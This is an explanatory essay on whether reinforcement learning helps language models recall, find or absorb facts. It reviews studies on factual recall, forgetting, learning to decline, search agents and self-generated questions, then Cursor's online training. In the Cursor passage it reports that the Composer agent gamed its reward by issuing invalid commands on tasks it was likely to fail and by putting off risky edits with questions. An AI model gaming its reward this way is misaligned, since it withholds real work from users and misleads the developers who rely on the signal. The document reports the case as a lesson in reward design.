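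The grader also needs the correct project code to check an answer, whereas a short program can check a sudoku or a travel plan without a reference solution. Models can't avoid this requirement by grading themselves, which barely helped on factual questions in Song and colleagues' experiments. Whoever writes the task must therefore already have the missing fact, and could instead put it in a document for the model to read.

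Few facts are this arbitrary. A model trained on some pharmacology will guess a round number of milligrams for a tablet's dose. If that leaves 100 equally likely doses, a group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of including the right one. So how much a model can discover by guessing depends on what it has already been trained on.

### Recalling facts the model has already read

Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the facts a model can give from its weights alone. Some of these facts are hard to retrieve. For example, when asked who wrote an obscure book, a model might name the right author in 5% of its answers and a more famous author in 40%. Reinforcement learning can reward the right answer because the model sometimes gives it.

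Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning can make such answers more reliable. They asked instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 8 billion parameters factual questions. The models had to give short answers without tools or written reasoning. A larger Qwen model compared each answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers trained the models using GRPO with five attempts per question, and went through the training questions, up to 10,000 of them, eight times.

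The researchers also had to keep facts from the training questions out of the test. For each test question, they looked up the ten most similar training questions and had a model check the close matches. If any of them covered the same fact, the researchers dropped the test question. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining questions.

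| Test | Before training | Imitating the known answers | Imitating its own correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 63.54% | 62.35% | 65.21% | 69.89% |
| Natural Questions | 30.15% | 29.45% | 36.70% | 46.39% |
| PopQA (many obscure people and things) | 23.52% | 29.52% | 27.75% | 31.44% |
| SimpleQA (especially hard questions) | 5.43% | 5.43% | 5.52% | 4.74% |

On Natural Questions, training models to imitate the known answers taught them those answers but did little for their recall of other facts. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved recall of facts that were not in the training questions. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 34.12%, almost the same as the 34.64% that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored before GRPO. The larger model rose to 49.61% after GRPO, and two other models gained 13 to 14 points. Taking the most common of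 32 answers from a model without GRPO training barely helped, because that answer was often wrong.

The grader may have made the gains look somewhat larger than they were. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, while the grader accepted 45 and 59. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence against reward hacking. But it rejected fewer correct answers after training, perhaps because the trained models worded their answers more definitely. The sample is too small to show how much of the improvement this explains.

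None of the methods produced a meaningful gain on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards, since the models almost never answered its questions correctly. That can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the other question sets, where rewards were plentiful, didn't improve much on SimpleQA either. Most of the answers were probably missing from the weights, or too hard to retrieve for this kind of training to help.

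Not every kind of practice on questions improves recall. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, applied the same method to questions that require combining several facts, and included a few related facts in the prompt. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions went from 28.7% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 30.8% to 32.0%. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the training questions and prompts were so different, but it suggests that the gains depend on practising direct recall.

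### Why the hardest questions helped most

To find out where the extra correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times before training. They then took the test questions for which the model's most probable answer had been wrong and counted how many it got right after training.

| Correct answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of failed questions the trained model got right |
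|---|---|
| None | 6–13% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| 65 or more | About 84% |

Training mostly turned correct answers that the model already gave fairly often into its first choice. This fits the results for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Trained models did as well with one or two attempts as untrained ones did with 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts each, the gap between them was much smaller. A few correct answers that had never appeared in 128 attempts before training also became the model's first choice. Yang and colleagues think the models had stored these facts but couldn't express them, though some of the answers could just be better guesses, for instance when a question asks for a country.

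The researchers also sorted the training questions by the same measure and trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the training data, but training on these alone produced about 83% of the improvement from the full set. Questions with 3 to 64 correct answers produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%.

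The test questions concerned different facts from the training questions, so memorizing the training answers could not have raised the scores. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models were learning facts they had lacked. A model may also be able to answer a question that it failed 128 times in a row. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Training then gives it 40 more attempts, five in each of eight passes, and it has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once even if its accuracy doesn't improve. For a fact that the model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing on each attempt, like the project code, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts is only 0.4%.

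Yang and colleagues saw this in the rewards for the hardest questions, which started close to zero and rose steadily as the models came across correct answers and training reinforced them. Easy questions gave the models less to learn from because all five attempts often succeeded. It is less clear what carries over from one fact to another, but it may be a general tendency to produce answers that the model would otherwise pass over for more familiar ones.

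### Finding one fact by way of others

Written reasoning gives a model another way to reach facts it can't recall directly. Medical codes, for example, are arranged in a hierarchy, and those from 57.0 to 57.99 all cover related procedures. A model that can't immediately recall that 57.95 means replacing a urinary catheter may remember what the neighbouring codes mean and work it out from them.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families on multiple-choice questions about such codes. They first asked for the answer alone, then told the models to work through the hierarchy before answering, which they call structured prompting.

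| Model family | Answer alone: ordinary model | Answer alone: reasoning model | Structured prompt: ordinary model | Structured prompt: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1% | 77.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 79.4% | 78.5% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.9% | 90.5% | 87.5% | 91.1% |

The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 fell from 23.7 points to 7.5, and the gap in the V3.1 family disappeared. The prompt contained no medical facts, so the ordinary models must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. However, multiple-choice questions suit this approach, because a rough idea of what the neighbouring codes cover can be enough to rule out three wrong options.

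These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each company's two models also differed in other parts of their training. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on questions from PopQA. For training, they chose facts that Qwen3-8B got wrong and whose two parts, such as a person and a birthplace, never appeared together in a large collection of web text. For testing, they chose facts that appeared often in that text but that the model had failed to give in three attempts. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so practice on birthplaces, for example, would not directly prepare a model for a test on occupations.

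Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while imitating the correct answers to the same training questions raised it to only 0.96%. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with imitation. Some improvement would be expected by luck, because the researchers had picked questions the model happened to fail, but the small gain from imitation suggests that luck contributed little. The model must also have been able to produce some of the training facts, or GRPO would have had no correct answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting how often two names appear together is only a rough guide to what a model has read.

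Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the model generated new attempts. It reached 2.40% when it imitated its own correct answers from a single set generated before training, and 9.62% when it kept generating new ones as it improved. The latter is statistically indistinguishable from GRPO's 10.1%. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO did much better than repeated imitation. One possible reason is that they refreshed the examples only after each pass through the questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues did so for every batch.

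Zhang and colleagues also checked the models' internal activations for signs that the stored facts had changed. They took 100 medical codes and gave each one to versions of Qwen2.5-32B twice, once as a question ("What is the description of...?") and once as a statement containing the answer. They compared each version's activations with the base model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the instruction-tuned version, the average similarity was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. The reasoning version's activations were also close to the base model's. In every version, activations differed more from the base model's for questions than for statements.

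The researchers conclude that post-training mainly changes how a model processes a question and leaves its factual knowledge in place. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.01 is small and similar activations don't prove that the facts are intact, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

Reasoning through a hierarchy can also make recall less accurate. In a test on patent categories, models had to recall the path from two categories up to the nearest one that contained both. On a measure of how accurately they recalled the path, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than R1 when the path had two steps (0.865 to 0.725), but R1 scored higher from four steps onwards. The figures are rough because there were only 20 questions per length, but reasoning seems to help most when a fact is several steps away.

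### What training makes a model forget

Reinforcement learning adds few new facts, so it matters whether the model keeps the ones it learned in pretraining. Training on a new task can damage older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor* (ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with imitation. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it for losses on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of versions with each method and compared the best trade-offs. For similar gains on the new task, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO, the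 reinforcement learning method, but fell substantially with imitation.

The explanation has to do with how far the model's probabilities move. Suppose an agent can choose a project either through a menu or by typing in a search box, and both work equally well. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever successful methods the agent already uses, so it might raise both in proportion. The clerks in a set of recordings, however, may always use the search box, and an agent that imitates them has to give up the menu for no benefit. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

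KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the probability of each behaviour before training and q is its probability afterwards.

| What the agent does | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the menu successfully | 40% | 78.4% | 1% |
| Uses the search box successfully | 10% | 19.6% | 97% |
| Fails | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.27 | 2.86 |

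Both trained agents in this example succeed 98% of the time, but the imitator has moved more than twice as far from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

In the image experiment, a network had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, and it could answer with any digit of the same kind. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitating a network already trained with reinforcement learning worked about as well as the reinforcement learning itself. The benefit therefore comes mostly from training on data close to what the model already does, as self-generated data normally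 is.

Ying and colleagues' results are similar, with MMLU at 70.84% before GRPO and 70.62% after. But these experiments used small models and fairly short training runs, and the benchmarks mostly cover common knowledge. A long run may change a model much more, especially with a method like ProRL that deliberately lets it drift from its starting point. The experiments also barely test whether a model keeps rarer facts, such as an obscure drug interaction, that it could only just recall before training.

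### Learning to decline

When a model doesn't have a fact, the next best thing is to say so. A simple pass-or-fail reward discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help. To make declining worthwhile, a developer can penalize wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right should answer only if

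p > c/(1 + c).

For c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and for c = 4 it is 80%.

A model can learn to decline by trial and error even when it can't learn the missing fact that way. Suppose it attempts the project-code task eight times, guessing wrong seven times and declining once. With c = 1, declining gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong guess gets about −0.4. Under the simple reward, all eight attempts would have scored 0, and the model would have learned nothing from them. A model can learn to decline this way only if it already declines occasionally.

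The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

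| Model | Guessing rate, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Carbon gave more wrong answers than Argon, but also more correct ones. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon answered 58 correctly, got about 5 wrong and declined 37, while Argon answered 48 correctly, got about 2 wrong and declined 50. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate of all, 1%, on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis.

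Guessing can also change a lot while knowledge changes little. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that, on that earlier version, GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy was only modestly higher. The guessing rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model scored higher on factual accuracy. These figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or any other training method, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and other post-training.

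### Which agent work needs stored facts

An agent repairing software needs to remember fairly few facts about the project because it can read the code, and failing tests reveal many of its mistakes. Similarly, an agent filing an expense report has to read English and understand what a receipt is, but it doesn't have to remember the company's limit for hotel bills if it can open the travel policy.

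Comparisons between leading models are consistent with this. Carbon and Opus 5.5 scored 59 and 62 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, despite their very different guessing rates. Carbon had the best overall score on AA-Omniscience at the time, but several models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that end in finished files. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on factual accuracy in November but was no better than GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent.

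Scientific work seems to depend more on stored knowledge. Carbon led Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks done on a computer, when it was released, and GPT-6.2 Astra led three weeks later. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash provides a more direct comparison because it kept up with the leading models on office automation but not on expert science. However, Carbon also led a test of routine business workflows, which is an exception to the pattern. This ranking remains tentative because no experiment has varied only a model's stored facts and measured the effect on different kinds of agent work.

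Stored facts matter most when an agent has no reason to suspect it is missing something. An agent that doesn't know the hotel limit can see that it needs it and look it up in the policy. But an agent preparing a prescription may not know that two common drugs are dangerous together, and if neither the software nor the instruction mentions the danger, nothing will prompt it to check.

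## Getting missing knowledge from documents, search and use

An agent can look up or measure many facts it would be unlikely to guess. One search of the company's project list would turn up project code 4071, and entering a March date would show whether the expense software still accepts it. Searching and testing carry over to other tasks, so reinforcement learning can teach them. The shortage of text that contains knowledge might therefore matter less for agents than for models that answer from memory, as long as somebody has written the facts down where the agent can find them.

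### How a search agent learns to search

A search agent is a language model with a search engine as a tool. A training rollout has five steps:

1. The agent receives a question, such as "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?"
2. It writes a query, perhaps "Sydney Opera House architect".
3. The search engine returns a few passages, which name Jørn Utzon.
4. The agent reads them and either writes another query, such as "Jørn Utzon birthplace", or gives an answer.
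5. A grader compares the answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

Training then makes the queries and answers from successful rollouts more probable. One such agent, Search-R1, was trained on questions and answers that people had written. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) compared Search-R1 with other ways of using the same instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The methods with search all used the same search engine and a copy of English Wikipedia.

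| Method | PopQA (obscure people and things) | MuSiQue (several facts in sequence) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 14.0% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 19.9% | 7.2% | 27.1% |
| Retrieved passages, no training | 39.2% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1, trained on human questions | 40.4% | 16.8% | 38.4% |
| Dr. Zero, trained on its own questions | 41.6% | 10.4% | 37.2% |

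On PopQA, giving the model documents nearly tripled its score, and training it on human questions to search added only about one point. On MuSiQue, documents alone helped little, but Search-R1's training nearly tripled the score achieved with documents alone. The documents supply the facts, and reinforcement learning teaches the agent to use one fact to find the next.

### Search agents that write their own questions

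Dr. Zero also removes the need for human questions. Its proposer starts from a passage, searches for related ones and writes a question whose answer depends on up to four linked facts. The solver, which starts as a copy of the same model, then tries to answer by searching. If k of its n attempts succeed, the proposer earns

(n − k)/(n − 1),

or nothing if all the attempts have the same result. With five attempts, a question that the solver answers once earns 1, and one that it answers four times earns 0.25. A smaller reward for correct formatting comes on top.

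Search makes rollouts slow, so the number needed to score questions matters. Ordinary GRPO would have the proposer write four questions from each starting passage and the solver attempt each one four times, for 20 rollouts in all. Dr. Zero has the proposer write only one question per passage and compares its reward with those of other questions that need the same number of facts. The solver attempts the question five times, for six rollouts in all.

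The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 32.6%, practically the same as Search-R1's 32.7%, and the larger version came within about a point. Dr. Zero was ahead on questions that need one fact but mostly behind on those that need several. Its gains also slowed or reversed within three rounds. The smaller model improved from 30.4% to 31.9% to 32.6%, while the larger one peaked at 37.2% in the second round and fell to 36.0% in the third. Yue, Upasani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the proposer's answers may be wrong or ambiguous, even though it must support them with passages.

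A later system, *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gets more out of each question by keeping a record of the searches that the proposer made while writing it, which is roughly the solution in reverse. *π-Play* gives this record to another copy of the model, the teacher, but not to the solver. The teacher recomputes the probability of each token in the solver's rollout given the record, and training moves the solver's probabilities towards the teacher's. The solver thus gets guidance at every token as well as the usual score, much as in Hübotter and colleagues' method of learning from error messages.

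| Starting model | Search-R1 | Dr. Zero | π-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2% | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 39.3% | 40.0% |

These are averages over the same seven tests. The record of searches seems to help, since on Qwen3-4B-Instruct a teacher that saw only the final answer brought the solver to 37.7%, no better than having no teacher (37.9%). The trained agent also needed only 1.9 searches per question, compared with 2.4 for Dr. Zero.

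The large lead over Search-R1 in the last row is less convincing. Search-R1 had scored 38.4% with the older Qwen2.5-7B, so 34.7% with a newer and larger model suggests a poor training run. Both studies suggest that self-written questions are about as good as human ones for this kind of practice. They relieve a shortage of tasks, but the facts still come from Wikipedia, which people wrote, and the tests all have short answers that a program can check.

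### Questions from a text that only the proposer sees

Documents can also improve models that work without a search tool. In self-play without documents, the proposer can ask only about what the model already knows. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a passage from the web and has it write a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver uses the same weights but never sees the passage. The passage can therefore supply a correct answer that the model didn't already know.

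The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solver's scores, s(1 − s), where s is the pass rate over eight attempts:

reward = exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The proposer's reward is 1 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.37 when one in eight succeeds, and 0.04 when all or none do. The proposer receives a penalty of 0.1 for an unusable question.

Liu, Jin and colleagues trained four base models with 20,000 documents and tested them on eleven math and general reasoning benchmarks. For comparison, they also ran R-Zero, which has no outside source of answers, and Absolute Zero, whose only outside source is a Python interpreter.

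| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

They attribute the difference to two known weaknesses of self-play without documents. Wrong answers build up from round to round, and questions grow repetitive because both roles know the same things. Each passage provides a reliable answer and a new subject.

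In an experiment on the smaller Qwen model, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them, which supports this explanation. The choice of documents also affected what the model got better at. When it used only mathematical web pages, it averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% when it used only general pages.

The exact size of SPICE's lead over the other methods needs confirmation. In 19 of the 44 individual results behind the table, its score equals the best alternative's to the decimal point, which seems too often to be a coincidence.

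SPICE also doesn't show that the solver absorbed the facts in the documents. The benchmarks mainly test reasoning, and the questions shifted toward reasoning during training. Given a passage about the solar system, the proposer wrote a question about the Moon's diameter after 50 training steps. By step 480, it wrote one about how far away a planet's star must be for the planet's moon to cover it exactly, which a solver can calculate. The solver can still learn an arbitrary fact only if it sometimes guesses right. Many of the questions are multiple-choice with four options, so lucky guesses are common. If two of eight guesses are right, the proposer gets a reward of 0.82, even though the solver had no knowledge of the subject. The documents therefore mostly supply tasks and correct answers for the grader.

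### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Models also need facts from after their pretraining ended. The simplest way to add them is to continue pretraining on new documents, but a model learns little from training on a short text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The base model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passages, and 33.5% after training on each passage.

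In the SEAL method, a model writes study notes listing the implications of a passage, then trains on the passage and the notes. It must then answer questions about the passage without seeing either. Reinforcement learning improves the notes. The model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and a separate copy of the model trains on each set. For each passage, the researchers keep the set that leads to the most correct answers. The model then learns to imitate the notes they kept, and the researchers repeat the process once.

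| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL scores 13.5 points higher than training on the passage alone. Having notes at all accounts for 6.2 of those points, and the other 7.3 come from reinforcement learning, which taught the model to write better notes from the facts in the passage.

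SEAL takes a lot of compute because scoring one set of notes means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers repeated each trial three times to reduce noise, so a round required 750 small training runs and took about six hours on two H100 chips. SEAL also needs a ready-made set of questions for every practice passage. The follow-up paper *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that people also designed the template for the notes.

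Forgetting is another problem. When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL updates the weights by imitation, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Running reinforcement learning again for every new document would be slower still. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, look for a way to do it once and reuse the result. They train a model on some practice documents, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers about them. Subtracting the weights before this second stage from those after it gives a "skill vector", a list of the changes that reinforcement learning made. To teach the model a new document, they train it on the text and add the same changes:

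new weights = weights after reading the new document + skill vector.

This works only if learning facts and learning to use them change the weights in different ways. Tang and colleagues found that the similarity between the two sets of changes was close to zero in almost every layer, whereas two separate rounds of training on text produced clearly similar changes.

On the single-passage SQuAD test, adding the skill vector raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%, compared with 47.0% for SEAL. With 200 passages at once, its advantage over SEAL almost disappeared. In these tests, which updated all of the model's weights, the skill vector reached 58.7%, SEAL 58.2% and GPT-4.1's notes 59.4%.

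In a further experiment, closer to agent work, the model had to call online tools from their names alone, recalling how each one worked from documentation it had trained on. The skill vector came from practice with film-related tools only, yet it raised the average success rate in 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%. In one case, a request failed because an Instagram account was private. The model without the skill vector invented tools, while the model with it handled the error.

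On ten long documents, direct reinforcement learning took 72 minutes per document on eight A100 chips to reach 44.0%, while the skill vector reached 44.6% with no further reinforcement learning. All these experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, so the method may not work as well on other models.

Lookup still looks better for most single facts. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model can understand its passages when they are in its context, and even in the best single-passage result above, the model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly. Storing knowledge in the weights is more attractive when an agent would otherwise have to reread the same large collection for every task, or when the answer depends on connecting information scattered across it.

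### Learning from people who use the agent

Users of a deployed agent give it real tasks, their own software as an environment and reactions that serve as a kind of grade, without any payment for labelling.

The programming company Cursor has described this in unusual detail. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

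0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when that chance exceeds 25%. This is the same idea as penalizing wrong answers to make a model decline when it is unsure. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new version on benchmarks before releasing it. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response time fell by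 10.3%.

These gains are modest, but they came from real work, which includes user reactions that a simulated environment has trouble reproducing. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues consider the user much harder to simulate than the computer.

Users' reactions are also an imperfect reward signal. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

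Privacy restricts this source of data where it might be most valuable. Large companies have a great deal of knowledge that isn't on the web, but much of it will stay out of training. Cursor, for example, never trains on code from customers who use its Privacy Mode, which is on by default for Enterprise teams.

Delayed outcomes are harder to use. Composer's users currently react to most edits within an hour, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work on longer tasks. They also expect it to become more informative, because users will judge finished work. If an auditor rejects an expense report after three months, a company that releases a new version of its agent every five hours could already have released about 430 newer versions. Cursor prefers to train on data from the current version, since older data makes it easier to reinforce a behaviour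 past the point where it helps.

Live use hasn't replaced environments built for training either. Cursor attributes the improvement in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, partly to generating more complex environments.

### Knowledge that an agent can't look up

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. An experienced clerk may know that one manager always questions taxi fares and that another approves anything under €50, though neither rule appears in the travel policy. Asking the clerk works only if the agent suspects there is something to ask about and the clerk can put the answer into words. The agent could also learn the pattern from enough rejected reports, but submitting them would annoy the managers. This is mainly an argument, since no experiment measures how much office work depends on unwritten rules. The closest evidence comes from Cursor's Tab model, where Jackson, Kravtsov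 and Jain note that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning could not always tell what a programmer will do next, because the available information doesn't determine it.

Private records exist in writing, but an agent needs permission to read them, which is easier to get when it works for their owner. A company that forbids training on its files may still let an agent open them for a particular task, as Cursor's customers do when they use Privacy Mode. The agent can then look up the company's hotel limit without the agent's developer learning it. But the developer can't use those files to build practice tasks, so the agent may be poorly prepared for the way that company organizes its work.

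Other facts are unknown to everyone until somebody runs an experiment. Silver and Sutton suggest tensile strength as a reward for an agent that designs materials, but physical tests can be slow. Builders commonly test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. Even if a laboratory could test every mixture in a batch at once, each training step would take four weeks. Ten steps, which Millidge says can be enough for large gains, would take about nine months, and the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training would take about 800 years. A simulation would be faster, but it can only reflect what people already know about concrete. This argument is weaker in some fields, since many chemical and biological tests take hours.

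The last gap is the background knowledge an agent needs in order to know what to search for, such as the fact that two drugs might interact. Software can force some searches, for instance by checking every prescription against a drug-interaction database, but somebody has to know the check is needed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that background knowledge still matters when an agent has tools. With the same search engine and copy of Wikipedia, Search-R1 averaged 32.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 38.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model may know more about what to look for, or it may just read and reason better.

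Cursor's experience also suggests that lookup can't fully replace stored knowledge. The company first continued pretraining an existing model to improve its knowledge and coding ability, and only then applied reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Rush adds in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing the model's prediction error in the first stage led to better results in the second. Composer can open a project's files and run its code, so the extra pretraining should have made little difference if lookup were enough. But better pretraining also improves skills such as writing code, and neither comparison isolates the ability to know what to look for.

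## How much of recent progress came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning

Cursor gained more from reinforcement learning after improving the base model, but that is evidence from one company's product. The forecast that self-generated data will make human data unimportant is about the whole field, and we can roughly test it against the past few years of progress. If it is right, agents should keep improving even when developers stop improving their base models, and a better base model should make little difference.

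The test is rough because a base model can improve without more human text, for instance through a better architecture or text that other models wrote. Post-training also includes imitation, so gains made after pretraining don't have to come from a model's own attempts. But in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of their base models, which companies rarely disclose, so a comparison is possible.

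### Scoring a base model

The measurements use log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is calculated by averaging −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

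Suppose the unseen text contains the words "attached the receipt to the", and two models have each read as far as "attached the".

| Next token | Weaker model's p | −ln p | Stronger model's p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receipt | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| to | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| the | 80% | 0.22 | 85% | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.07 | | 0.76 |

Most of the difference comes from "receipt", the hardest word to predict. A log-perplexity of L means the right token typically gets a probability of e^(−L), so a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises that probability from about 37% to about 47%.

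### Three years of progress on similar base models

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). All were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models hadn't trained on. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

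The table shows the two together. The index scores and the losses next to them come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the other losses come from 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) ("Humanity is running out of time"), and the last is from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes internal model figure of 0.732").

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of its base model | Capability index |
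|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | – |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | – |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from the extra computation that o1 and o3 use to reason before they answer, though reinforcement learning taught them to use it well. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but didn't reason at length before answering, and it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

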